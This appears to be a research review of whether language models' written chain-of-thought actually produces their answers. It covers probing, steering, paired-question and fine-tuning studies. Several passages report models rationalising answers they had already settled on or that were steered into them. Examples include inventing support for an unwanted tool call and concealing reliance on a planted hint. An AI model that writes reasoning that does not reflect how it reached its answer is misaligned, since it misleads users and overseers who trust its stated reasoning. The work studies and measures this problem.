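| Paraphrases of the 480 million tokens, with reasoning added | 19.36 |
| The 480 million tokens with inferred thoughts | 25.38 |

The rise from 5.7 to 25.4 per cent compares the last row with the first, where the model trained repeatedly on the same pages. Fresh text accounts for some of that gap. More important, GPT-4o-mini is a much stronger model than TinyLlama, and its thoughts add knowledge that the pages didn't contain. The paraphrases also came from GPT-4o-mini, so the six-point gap between the last two rows is probably the fairest measure of the format itself. But the stronger teacher doesn't explain the whole gain. After starting with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, TinyLlama went on to write its own, and its MATH accuracy improved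 over three rounds of training on them.

Ishibashi and colleagues got smaller gains with more evenly matched models. They trained the base version of Gemma 2 9B on mathematical and scientific text, with hidden thoughts that the instruction-tuned version had written. The trained model scored 69.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 67.3 per cent after training on the same text without the thoughts.

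Both results support the claim that human text omits steps worth learning, but neither measures decoupling. Higher accuracy shows that training with the thoughts helped, not that the answers depend on what the model writes. Ruan and colleagues came closest to testing that dependence. They made the trained model reason in ordinary text instead of the special thought format, and its accuracy fell to 20.34 per cent. But the model was still reasoning in writing, so the drop reflects the change in format.

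GPT-4o-mini wrote each thought with the author's next sentences in view, so the thoughts themselves also came after the conclusion. In one of Ishibashi and colleagues' legal examples, the text concerns a court that will redact commercial information from its decision. In the reconstructed thinking, GPT-4o-mini writes "OK, I need to justify redacting information" before turning to the grounds. Because a model made this thinking up, it isn't evidence of how the judge thought. But training on such thoughts still raised accuracy, so a model can learn something useful from reasoning written with the conclusion in view.

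### Why steps can help when nobody has written an explanation

The assumption so far has been that a model learns to reason in writing by copying people who explain things. But *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) shows that written steps can help a model that has never seen an explanation.

Their idea is that text is local, meaning each document covers a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but perhaps no page gives the climate of France's capital. A model trained on such pages may get that climate wrong if asked directly, but right if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

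They prove a simple version of this. Take a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, and a model that sees only neighbouring pairs in training. Their training objective combines the usual loss with a term that pulls every prediction towards uniform. For two variables that are not neighbours, the model has nothing else to go on, so its direct estimate is uniform. If it works through the variables in between, its expected estimate becomes

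λ · p + (1 − λ) · (1/k)

where p is the true probability, k is the number of possible values, and λ lies between 0 and 1. With two values, a true probability of 0.9 and λ = 0.8, the stepwise estimate is 0.82 and the direct estimate is 0.5. Prystawski and colleagues call this advantage of the stepwise estimate the reasoning gap.

They then trained small transformers from scratch on data from ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables linked by probabilistic dependencies. Each training sample listed the values of some of the variables in random order. In the local condition, the listed variables were close to one another in the dependency network. Certain pairs of variables never appeared together in a sample, and the models were tested on estimating one variable in such a pair from the other.

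After local training, the models estimated these unseen pairs much better when they first wrote down values for intermediate variables. They did about as well when they chose the intermediates themselves as when the experimenters supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant variables did not help, so the benefit came from the content of the steps, not the extra tokens. Writing steps did not help substantially when each training sample showed nearly all the variables. When the samples grouped weakly related variables, the models never learned reliable links to chain together. Each stepwise estimate was the average of ten sampled chains, because a single chain was often far off.

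These worlds are very simple, and the theorem doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. It predicts a uniform guess for unseen pairs, but the models' direct guesses followed how common each value was overall. Still, the experiment weakens the argument that model reasoning is decoupled from the answer because people wrote their explanations after reaching their conclusions. Even if every explanation in a corpus only justified its conclusion, the way facts are scattered across documents could still make written steps useful to a model.

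The same experiment also shows when training puts no pressure on a model to use intermediate steps. For strongly related pairs that had appeared together in local training, the models' direct estimates were almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004, so intermediate steps could add almost nothing. The same is true of a question that often appears next to its answer in the corpus. A model can write out a sound derivation for it, copied from people who did derive the answer, without needing any of the steps to produce the answer itself.

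## Why might a model settle on an answer before it writes its reasoning?

A model that can guess the answer from the question alone doesn't need written steps to produce it. The next-token loss also rewards making that guess early, because knowing the answer makes it easier to predict how an explanation will begin. A model trained this way could hold an answer in its activations before it writes any reasoning, and then write reasoning that fits that answer.

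### How a guess helps predict an explanation

Suppose the author of an explanation r already knew the answer a to the question q. For someone who has seen only the question, the probability of the explanation is

p(r | q) = Σₐ p(a | q) · p(r | q, a)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. To predict the explanation, a network can estimate how likely each answer is, work out what an author would write in support of each, and average those predictions, giving more weight to the likelier answers.

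For example, suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, and that a certain opening phrase follows 70 per cent of "yes" answers and 20 per cent of "no" answers. A network with no idea of the answer gives the phrase a probability of 45 per cent. Its expected loss on whether the phrase appears is 0.688 nats. A network that knows the answer uses 70 or 20 per cent as appropriate, and its loss falls to 0.556. Imperfect guesses come in between:

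| Accuracy of the guess (per cent) | Expected loss on the phrase (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.688 |
| 60 | 0.683 |
| 90 | 0.605 |
| 100 | 0.556 |

A guess that is right 60 per cent of the time barely reduces the training loss, while one that is right 90 per cent of the time achieves most of the possible reduction. The guess helps most at the very start, because once the phrase has appeared, a reader can infer from the text alone that the answer is "yes" with 78 per cent probability.

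This argument follows from the form of the loss, not from experiments. If it is right, a probe should find the answer before the reasoning begins when the answer is easy to guess from the question, and should find little trace of it otherwise.

The formula holds for any collection of texts, whether the writers reached their answers before or after writing the reasoning. But guessing the answer early helps prediction only if explanations for different answers begin differently. A worked solution for the perimeter of a right triangle begins with the Pythagorean theorem whatever the perimeter is, so guessing 30 doesn't help predict the first line. Training therefore encourages early guessing mainly through explanations that only justify their answers, rather than derive them.

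The formula also averages over the possible answers instead of selecting one. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the best predictor gives the phrase its 45 per cent probability without favouring either answer. The program then picks the opening words partly at random, and the rest of the explanation follows from them. In such a case, the first few written words settle the answer, so no probe could have found it beforehand. A network has an answer before it starts writing only when its estimate already clearly favours one.

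### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso looked for answers that models had settled on before reasoning. They studied five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, an action is socially acceptable, a statement about sport is plausible, or a conclusion follows from clues about the order of objects.

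Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at that final colon for 500 questions per task. They separately averaged the activations that led to "yes" and those that led to "no", then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. They scored 500 new questions by how closely the activations pointed along this direction. They report the result as an AUC, which here is the chance that a question the model went on to answer "yes" scores higher than one it answered "no". Random scores would give 0.5.

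The table averages the results over the five models. The last two columns show how often a correct answer changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots, and when they replaced it with reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Probe AUC | Changed by dots (%) | Changed by misleading reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
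| Anachronisms | 78.4 | 79.6 | 0.996 | 7 | 68 |
| Social acceptability | 85.8 | 85.6 | 0.996 | 1 | 18 |
| Sports | 72.2 | 81.5 | 0.910 | 24 | 36 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6 | 78.2 | 0.748 | 6 | 32 |

The probe results broadly fit the prediction. Reasoning hardly changes average accuracy on anachronisms or social questions, and the probe is nearly perfect on both. It is weakest on logical deduction, where the models do worst without reasoning.

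The details fit less well. Reasoning helps about as much on sports as on logical deduction, yet the probe does far better on sports. On logical deduction, the probe worked best for Gemma 2 9B (0.878), which also gained the most from reasoning on that task. The probe may be picking up features of the wording that correlate with the right answer but that the model can't use when it has to answer immediately.

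The test with dots suggests that most answers stay the same without the reasoning, but some of those matches could be chance. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random will repeat its earlier answer half the time, so if the answer changes in 20 per cent of cases, the model could be guessing in 40 per cent. Cox and colleagues also used only 50 questions for each combination of model and task.

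The last column, which matters more for decoupling, shows how often models switched answers after GPT-5 made small edits to their own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On anachronisms, where the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly, every model switched in more than half of cases. A model can therefore hold an answer before it writes its reasoning and still change it when the text implies a different one. The best predictor in the two-signal example is similar, since it weighs a direct guess against the text. In ordinary use, the two rarely conflict, because a model that holds an answer tends to write reasoning that agrees with it.

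Models trained to reason at length also show early decisions. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026) studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on requests where the model must decide whether to call an outside tool, such as a search or weather service. On two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, probes predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning. Their AUC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

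The signal weakened about a twentieth of the way into the reasoning, then recovered until it was almost perfect at the end. The probe's early reading matched its reading at the end more than 80 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches may be errors by the probe, but the rest would be decisions that changed while the model was writing. (Boppana and colleagues use similar probes in *Reasoning Theater*, also from 2026, to separate forming a belief from continuing to reason for show.)

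In multiple-choice questions, the early answer seems to form while the network is processing the options, before any reasoning begins. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, a study of models from three families presented at the ICML conference in 2026, locates a signal for whether each option is correct at the option's last few tokens and the delimiter after it. This signal can't be the whole mechanism because, as the LessWrong essay *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out, a network can't always judge an option from that option and the text before it. For example, it can't judge "None of the above" when that option comes first. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, report a second stage that would help with this, in which the position of the winning option becomes readable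 immediately after the last option.

### Pushing the early answer the other way

A probe finds only a correlation, so researchers test whether the network uses the signal by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes. If the network uses that direction, steering along it should change the answer from "yes" to "no".

Cox and colleagues steered models along the probe's direction at every token after the prompt, then compared this with equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to it. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers for every model and task. Random pushes also changed many answers, but the share levelled off at around half, as we would expect if the pushes disturbed the model so much that it guessed. The gap was widest for the largest models, because random pushes affected them less.

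The reasoning that came with the changed answers took several forms. One was what Cox and colleagues call confabulation. After a push towards "yes" on a question about sport, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Another was what they call non-entailment. A model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then answered that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

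They used GPT-5-mini to sort such cases, and checked its consistency on a sample of 200. On the first pass, it labelled 47 cases as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, and 108 as both, meaning that the premises were false and the answer didn't follow from them. It labelled the other 5 as sound, presumably by mistake, since every answer was wrong. So in 148 of the 200 cases, the wrong answer didn't follow from the reasoning the model had written.

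Cox and colleagues argue that the non-entailment cases count against an explanation in which steering changes the reasoning and the reasoning then changes the answer. If that were all that happened, the reasoning should support the new answer. But steering was still on when the model wrote its final "yes" or "no", so it may have changed that answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest switching steering off before the answer to test it. The 108 incoherent cases show that strong steering also damages reasoning in general, and such cases became more common as steering grew stronger.

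Esakkiraja and colleagues steered decisions about tools in both directions, on 100 new examples per direction. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed at the strongest setting, with the models' thinking mode on.

| Model and benchmark | From calling a tool to not calling | From not calling a tool to calling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
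| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

Their abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 per cent. As a control, they steered with a direction for true and false statements taken from an unrelated task, with activations of similar size. This changed no decisions, so the effect isn't a general result of disturbing the network. Steering with the original direction left some decisions unchanged in every cell, and most unchanged in four of the eight, so the early signal is probably one influence among several.

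Steering had less effect when Qwen3-4B responded with its thinking mode off. On When2Call, for instance, it removed 18 per cent of tool calls, compared with 49 per cent when the model reasoned first. If the early decision simply bypassed the reasoning, adding reasoning shouldn't make the decision easier to change. Steering may have worked partly by biasing the written reasoning, which then led to a different decision. But a longer response also contains more steered tokens, so the model received more steering in total, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

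GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how the reasoning had changed. In one example, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning covered the same facts but concluded that the user must have wanted to set the volume, and the model set it to 100.

This rationalising was much more common when steering produced a tool call than when it removed one. Across both models and benchmarks, the judges agreed on 161 cases where steering had produced a call, and in 156 of them the model had invented support for the call or had noticed an obstacle and dismissed it. They agreed on 88 cases where steering had removed a call, and only 4 fell into those categories. More often in these cases, the model wavered or deliberated for much longer than before. The examples may partly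 explain the difference, because a model has to make something up to justify calling a tool when none fits the request, but it can nearly always find a reason for caution.

In the multiple-choice study, steering models along the correctness direction similarly led them to write false reasoning in support of whichever option the researchers had picked. The study found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, as the derivation predicts.

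### Early signals that steering doesn't move

Information that can be read from a network can't always be used to change what the network does. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) concerns medical questions that models get right on other attempts but get wrong after extended reasoning. A probe detected these failures with 71.6 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50, but none of 29 ways of steering along fixed directions corrected them. The signal overlapped heavily with other information in the activations, which may be why steering failed.

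Cox and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Their probe predicted its answers on anachronisms with an AUC above 0.9, but steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did. They speculate that such models' answers depend more on the written reasoning and less on the early signal. Steering might instead have failed because the method doesn't suit this model. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which different parts of the network handle different tokens, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering tests because they thought this design needed a different technique.

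The meaning of the probe's direction is also uncertain. When Cox and colleagues translated their directions back into words, the closest matches tended to be general concepts. For anachronisms, one was "impossible". They conclude that the network probably stores a judgement about the question, from which the answer follows, rather than anything like "my answer is A". On that reading, a model settles on an answer much as a person does when they notice an iPhone in a story about Iwo Jima. The judgement comes first because it takes no work, and the reasoning then spells it out.

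### Working backwards from a suggested answer

An early answer can also come from the user. Lindsey and colleagues traced such a case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 (retold by Barez and colleagues). The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in several steps that ended at 4. Along the way, it gave a cosine the value 0.8, which is the value needed to reach 4.

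Lindsey and colleagues used attribution analysis, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, and found that the 0.8 came from the hint. The network had worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value that would lead there. In terms of the mixture formula, the hint made one answer nearly certain, and the model wrote the kind of derivation that goes with that answer.

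The same group found that Claude picks a rhyming word before it writes the line that leads to it, so writing towards an ending already chosen may be a fairly general ability. This is harmless in verse, but readers of a calculation will assume that 0.8 was computed, and models often don't mention that they relied on a hint.

The reasoning in the Haiku example is post-hoc, but it isn't clearly decoupled from the answer computation. Five times the written 0.8 is 4, and the network may have used that step when it wrote its final answer. If so, changing 0.8 to 0.6 might have changed the answer to 3. An early answer can affect the final one directly or by shaping the reasoning, and editing the reasoning would leave the final answer unchanged only if the effect is direct. The example shows how the hint reached the reasoning, but a single example can't show how often models work backwards.

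### Asking the same question both ways round

Hints and steering are both artificial. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for post-hoc reasoning in ordinary questions, using pairs such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where exactly one answer should be "yes". They built 4,834 pairs on topics such as film release dates and the locations of places, choosing items with similar values and filtering out ambiguous cases. Each model answered every question ten times, with reasoning.

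A pair of questions counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that type had to lean towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 per cent. And the correct answer to the question it got wrong more often had to go against that lean.

One pair of questions compares the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash said no in 198 of 200 attempts, and reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again said no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the published example, it argued that "south of" has no meaning for places on different continents.

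The table shows the share of pairs that Arcuschin and colleagues flagged for some of the models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs (per cent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04 |

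The last figure represents two pairs and partly reflects refusals. With a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to give a clear answer at least once on 27 per cent of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5 per cent, but the share of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. Manual inspection suggested that, on some of these questions, the model was now making up reasons for an answer it had previously declined to give. The researchers estimate that about 2 per cent of the dataset is still ambiguous, so differences between the lowest rates mean little.

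The higher rates are harder to dismiss. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, about three-quarters of the flagged pairs still qualified.

These results don't establish that the answer came first. As Arcuschin and colleagues note, a change of wording might lead a model to recall different facts, and its answer might then follow from those facts. Among models with at least 30 flagged pairs, the typical model changed only its facts in about half of them, for instance by giving the same film two different release dates. In another 18 per cent, it kept its facts and changed its argument, as in the salt flat example, so faulty recall can't explain those pairs. For the rest, the main evidence that the answer came first is that the errors consistently favoured the model's lean, and that probes could partly detect the lean before the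 reasoning began.

The mixture derivation accounts for a model that leans towards "no" and writes text to match, but it doesn't explain the strength of the lean. When two items have similar values, the answer is hard to guess, so a well-calibrated predictor would answer "yes" in some responses and "no" in others. Flagged pairs, however, had the same answer in at least 15 of 20 responses, so something else must strengthen the lean.

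### Does pretraining produce the early answer?

Almost all of these experiments used models trained further with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so they can't show that imitating human text is the cause. The best evidence on that comes from base models.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested base and fine-tuned versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The models briefly explained their choice before picking one of several options. A small neural network, called a probe, used the activations at the end of the prompt to predict which option the model would pick, and it did clearly better than chance for both base and fine-tuned models. Probes trained on one set of questions also predicted above chance on another, so they weren't just picking up quirks of one dataset.

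Early answers can therefore arise without fine-tuning. But the explanations in this test were short, and the worked examples in the base models' prompt more or less named the answer straight away. One reads, "If Sammy wants to find people, he would logically go to populated areas". Predicting the choice from the end of the prompt therefore meant looking about a dozen words ahead, not past several paragraphs of reasoning. Dong and colleagues also didn't intervene on the activations, and they leave open whether the early signal influences what the model writes.

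On the paired questions, the base model Llama 3.1 70B was unfaithful on 3.25 per cent of pairs, compared with 2.09 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Arcuschin and colleagues infer that a learned habit of pleasing human raters can't fully explain the unfaithfulness, and the comparison supports that limited conclusion.

Later training can still change how easily a probe reads a network. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, after each training stage. The probes decoded information that the model had to track in its context, not answers to questions. Their accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then stayed about the same through the later stages. According to the paper, this doesn't establish which stage formed the underlying representation. Likewise,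 when a probe is nearly perfect on an instruction-tuned model, the signal may have been much fainter, or harder to find, after pretraining.

Even a strong early signal in a base model wouldn't confirm the mixture derivation. A network that can tell that an iPhone doesn't belong in 1945 will represent that fact because it helps predict stories, corrections and jokes as well as explanations. This simpler account also predicts early answers on easy questions, so distinguishing it from the mixture derivation requires changing the training text. One could train two models on the same questions and answers, giving one model explanations that begin differently for each answer and the other step-by-step derivations that begin the same way whatever the answer. The mixture derivation predicts a stronger early signal in the first model, but none of these studies varied the explanations in this way.

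Cox and colleagues suggest another cause. A model that is already confident in an answer gains little from deriving it again, and if it makes a mistake partway through, returning to its first answer may work better than continuing from the mistake. Any training that favours correct answers and short responses would encourage both behaviours, even in a model that had never been trained on examples of people justifying conclusions.

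## What does fine-tuning on worked solutions change?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token loss as pretraining and changes only the training text. A developer chooses the worked solutions, and what the model learns about the link between reasoning and answer depends on how those solutions were produced.

### How developers get worked solutions

The simplest way to produce worked solutions is to have a person or a model solve each question q without seeing the right answer, writing out reasoning r that ends in an answer. A developer who knows the right answers can then discard the solutions that end in a wrong one. Alternatively, the developer can show the person or model the right answer a and ask for reasoning that leads to it.

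Discarding solutions with wrong answers changes which reasoning the model is trained on. A passage r appears among the remaining solutions with probability proportional to p(r | q) · p(a | q, r), so by Bayes' rule these passages follow the distribution p(r | q, a). Filtered solutions therefore depend on the answer too, although their writers didn't know it beforehand. A writer who has seen the answer may produce text that no solver would have written.

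The filter checks only the answer. Suppose a model properly works out the answer in half of its attempts, and in the other half writes reasoning that supports nothing in particular and then guesses. The better it guesses, the more of this unsupported reasoning survives:

| How the model guesses | Guesses that are right (per cent) | Kept solutions with unsupported reasoning (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
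| At random among five options | 20 | 17 |
| At random between two options | 50 | 33 |
| By a good direct route | 90 | 47 |

When a model can often get the right answer directly from the question, a right answer is poor evidence that the written reasoning led to it, and the training text will contain reasoning that played no part in the answer.

### STaR and its "rationalization" step

The best-known early use of such a filter is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *STaR*. They started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a prompt of about ten worked examples. GPT-J wrote reasoning and an answer for every training question, and they kept the solutions with right answers. They fine-tuned the original model on these, used the tuned model to write a new set, and repeated this until accuracy stopped improving. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in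 LLMs* (2025) notes that the fine-tuning objective is the standard one.

A question that the model never gets right adds nothing to this training set, so Zelikman and colleagues introduced a step they called rationalization, a term Rajani and colleagues had used for explanations written after the answer. They marked the right answer in the prompt, asked the model for reasoning, and removed the mark before training, as if the model had reasoned without it. In one example from their prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and they marked "grocery cart" as correct. The sample reasoning rewords the question, saying that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checking out, and then names the cart as the option that makes the most sense.

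The filter still required these solutions to end in the right answer, but this check is weak because the model could copy the answer from its prompt. The weakness matters less for addition, the other main task, because the model had to write out the sum column by column, and that procedure determines each step whether or not the model has been given the total.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, STaR reached 72.5 per cent, 12.5 points above GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly and close to the 73.0 per cent of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. On addition, it reached 89.5 per cent after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3 per cent for a model trained without written steps. Zelikman and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test whether the answers depended on the written steps, though the gains over direct answering suggest that the steps helped.

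Fine-tuning on a rationalized solution encourages the model to commit to an answer early. The mark showing the correct answer has been removed, so the model must predict the reasoning from the question alone, which is easier if it guesses the answer early. This training doesn't encourage the model to ignore the reasoning when it gives its final answer, because the reasoning usually states the answer and the model can copy it.

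### Reasoning written backwards from an answer

Developers often have many questions with good answers but no reasoning, so they ask a model to write the reasoning that leads from each question to its answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this practice in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They note that this model sees the answer A when it writes the reasoning R, so it samples from P(R | Q, A), but the student model trained on that reasoning must later produce its own from the question Q alone, sampling from P(R | Q).

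They measure the answer's influence on the reasoning, which they call anchoring, in three ways.

- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that reappear in the reasoning. It leaves out words already in the question and gives rarer words more weight.
- Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in the model's uncertainty about the next token when it can see the answer. If two continuations are equally likely without the answer and one is certain with it, the drop at that token is 1 bit.
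- Probabilistic anchoring is the share of the model's initial surprise at the answer that the reasoning removes. If the answer costs 2 bits per token given the question alone, and 1 bit given the reasoning as well, the score is 0.5.

A high probabilistic score doesn't show whether the reasoning derives the answer or justifies it, and Peng and colleagues treat only a disproportionately high score as a warning. Trajectory anchoring is more informative here because it measures how much knowing the answer helps predict the reasoning. The more it helps, the more a model can improve its predictions by guessing the answer early. Trajectory anchoring should be low for a derivation such as the perimeter calculation.

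Peng and colleagues tested four ways of asking Qwen3-4B-Thinking for the missing reasoning, using queries that people had put to chatbots. Each answer was a whole reply rather than a number or a letter. The first prompt made no special request, the second told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, and the third was a harsher version of the second that added threats. The fourth method, their own remedy, has the model first write a skeleton, which is a list of abstract steps with labels such as "plan", "inference" and "backtrack". Each step has a short description that leaves out the values, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from this list, with the answer still in view. The scores below are on a common scale that the researchers set with reference texts.

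| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special request | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer removed a few of the answer's words from the reasoning but made the reasoning easier to predict from the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who keep thinking of a white bear because they are trying not to. The comparison is only suggestive, because their measures use the model's output probabilities and can't show what the model represents internally.

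Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned models on each kind of reasoning for 100,000 chat queries. Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. It scored 33.3 per cent after training on ordinary answer-visible reasoning, and 44.2 per cent after training on reasoning that a specially tuned teacher wrote with a version of the skeleton method. The larger Qwen3-32B fell from 73.3 per cent to 56.7 per cent with ordinary answer-visible reasoning and 59.2 per cent with the teacher's reasoning. Peng and colleagues conclude that answer-visible reasoning teaches a linear, confident style that fails when the model hasn't been given the answer.

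The drop on AIME is too large to be explained only by the teacher having seen the answers. The chat queries contained little competition mathematics, as the paper acknowledges, and Qwen3-8B already reasoned well, so any new writing style might have disrupted its reasoning. The AIME test did not include a student trained on the same queries with reasoning that the teacher wrote without seeing the answer.

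They made that comparison on a smaller set of 16,000 queries, scored on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended replies. With Qwen3-Max-Preview as the teacher, reasoning written without seeing the answer scored 45.2, the best of three such attempts scored 46.7, and ordinary answer-visible reasoning scored 44.0. The skeleton method scored 48.2, and the version with the tuned teacher scored 55.1. The ranking was the same with Kimi2.5 as both teacher and judge. Ordinary answer-visible reasoning scored 1.2 points below a single blind attempt with Qwen3-Max-Preview and 2.4 points below with Kimi2.5 (35.4 against 37.8). Both skeleton methods beat blind solving, although their writer also saw the answer. This fits the earlier point that the order in which a writer worked can affect training only through the wording.

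These scores all measure the quality of the student's replies. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether cutting or corrupting the student's own reasoning changed its answers, so their results give a plausible cause of decoupling but don't show that decoupling resulted.

### A model trained to justify a given answer

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model to reason post hoc, to check whether their measures would detect it. They fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think on 5,000 solved problems for each of three puzzles: finding the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected region in a grid. Another model, Qwen3-4B, solved at most 18 per cent of each type of puzzle without reasoning and over 90 per cent with it.

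A control model was trained on the question, the reasoning and the answer. The post-hoc model was trained on the same reasoning and answers, but its prompts also contained the correct answer and a request for "plausible reasoning for this answer". The reasoning still derived the answer step by step, but the model no longer needed it because it could copy the answer from the prompt.

Their main measure for this case is necessity. It compares the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, p₁, with the probability of the same answer when the prompt forbids reasoning, p₀:

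necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀)

Necessity is 0.9 if log p₁ is −0.1 and log p₀ is −1.9, and 0 if the two are equal. During training, necessity fell in the post-hoc model relative to the control, as Liu and colleagues had predicted.

However, the prompts for this measurement also contained the answer, even in the condition without reasoning. The low score therefore largely reflects the model repeating the answer in its prompt. We can't infer from it what the model would do if given only the question, and on puzzles this hard it would probably still need the reasoning steps.

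The post-hoc model also differs from STaR in this respect. Zelikman and colleagues removed the answer from the prompt before training, so their model had to derive it from the reasoning or guess it. Liu and colleagues left it in, so their model could just copy it, and the loss did not push the model to use its own steps. The same worked solution can therefore train a model to use its reasoning or to ignore it, depending on whether the answer is also in the prompt.

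Another model from Liu and colleagues comes closer to decoupling without being given the answer. They trained it to write reasoning about an unrelated puzzle, such as calendar dates for a question about binary strings, and then give the right answer to the original question. As training went on, its answers depended less on the content of the reasoning. But they found it hard to keep the model accurate, as one would expect on puzzles that need written steps.

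Both models show that SFT can produce reasoning the answer doesn't need, but not how often ordinary SFT does so, because Liu and colleagues designed the data to produce that result and real training questions seldom include the answer. Their method also compares each model with its own starting point, which they assume doesn't have this problem.

### When imitation makes a model use its reasoning more

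Distillation, in which one model trains on reasoning written by another, seems to have the opposite effect. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to answer multiple-choice questions before any reasoning and again after it. The questions came from areas such as everyday knowledge, law-school admission tests and graduate-level science. The three models distilled from DeepSeek R1 changed their initial answer in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for instruction-tuned models and 24 per cent for models trained to reason through reinforcement learning.

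The distilled models' confidence in their final answer also rose during the reasoning, often sharply at the last step, while the instruction-tuned models' confidence usually stayed flat. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the distilled models learned procedures from R1's reasoning that they could apply to many questions. They also point out that these models weren't later trained on human ratings, so they were under less pressure to write what people like to read. Their experiment doesn't test either explanation.

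The accuracy figures suggest a less flattering explanation, that the distilled model's first answers are poor. On CommonsenseQA, the distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 19 per cent without reasoning, which is about chance for five options, and 86 per cent with it. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 87 per cent without reasoning and 86 per cent with it. A random first pick among five options will differ from the final answer about 80 per cent of the time, so poor first answers may account for much of the 65 per cent rate of changed answers.

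The distilled model may also have been able to answer everyday questions without reasoning, even though it scored only 19 per cent when asked to do so. That score is odd, because the model scored 86 per cent on law-school reading comprehension both with and without reasoning. It had learned always to reason first, so a prompt that demanded an immediate answer may have disrupted its response. If so, the low score reflects the prompt rather than an inability to compute the answers directly.

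Reasoning could be unfaithful even when the model used it to reach its answer. When a planted hint changed a distilled model's answer, the reasoning often led towards the hinted option without mentioning the hint.

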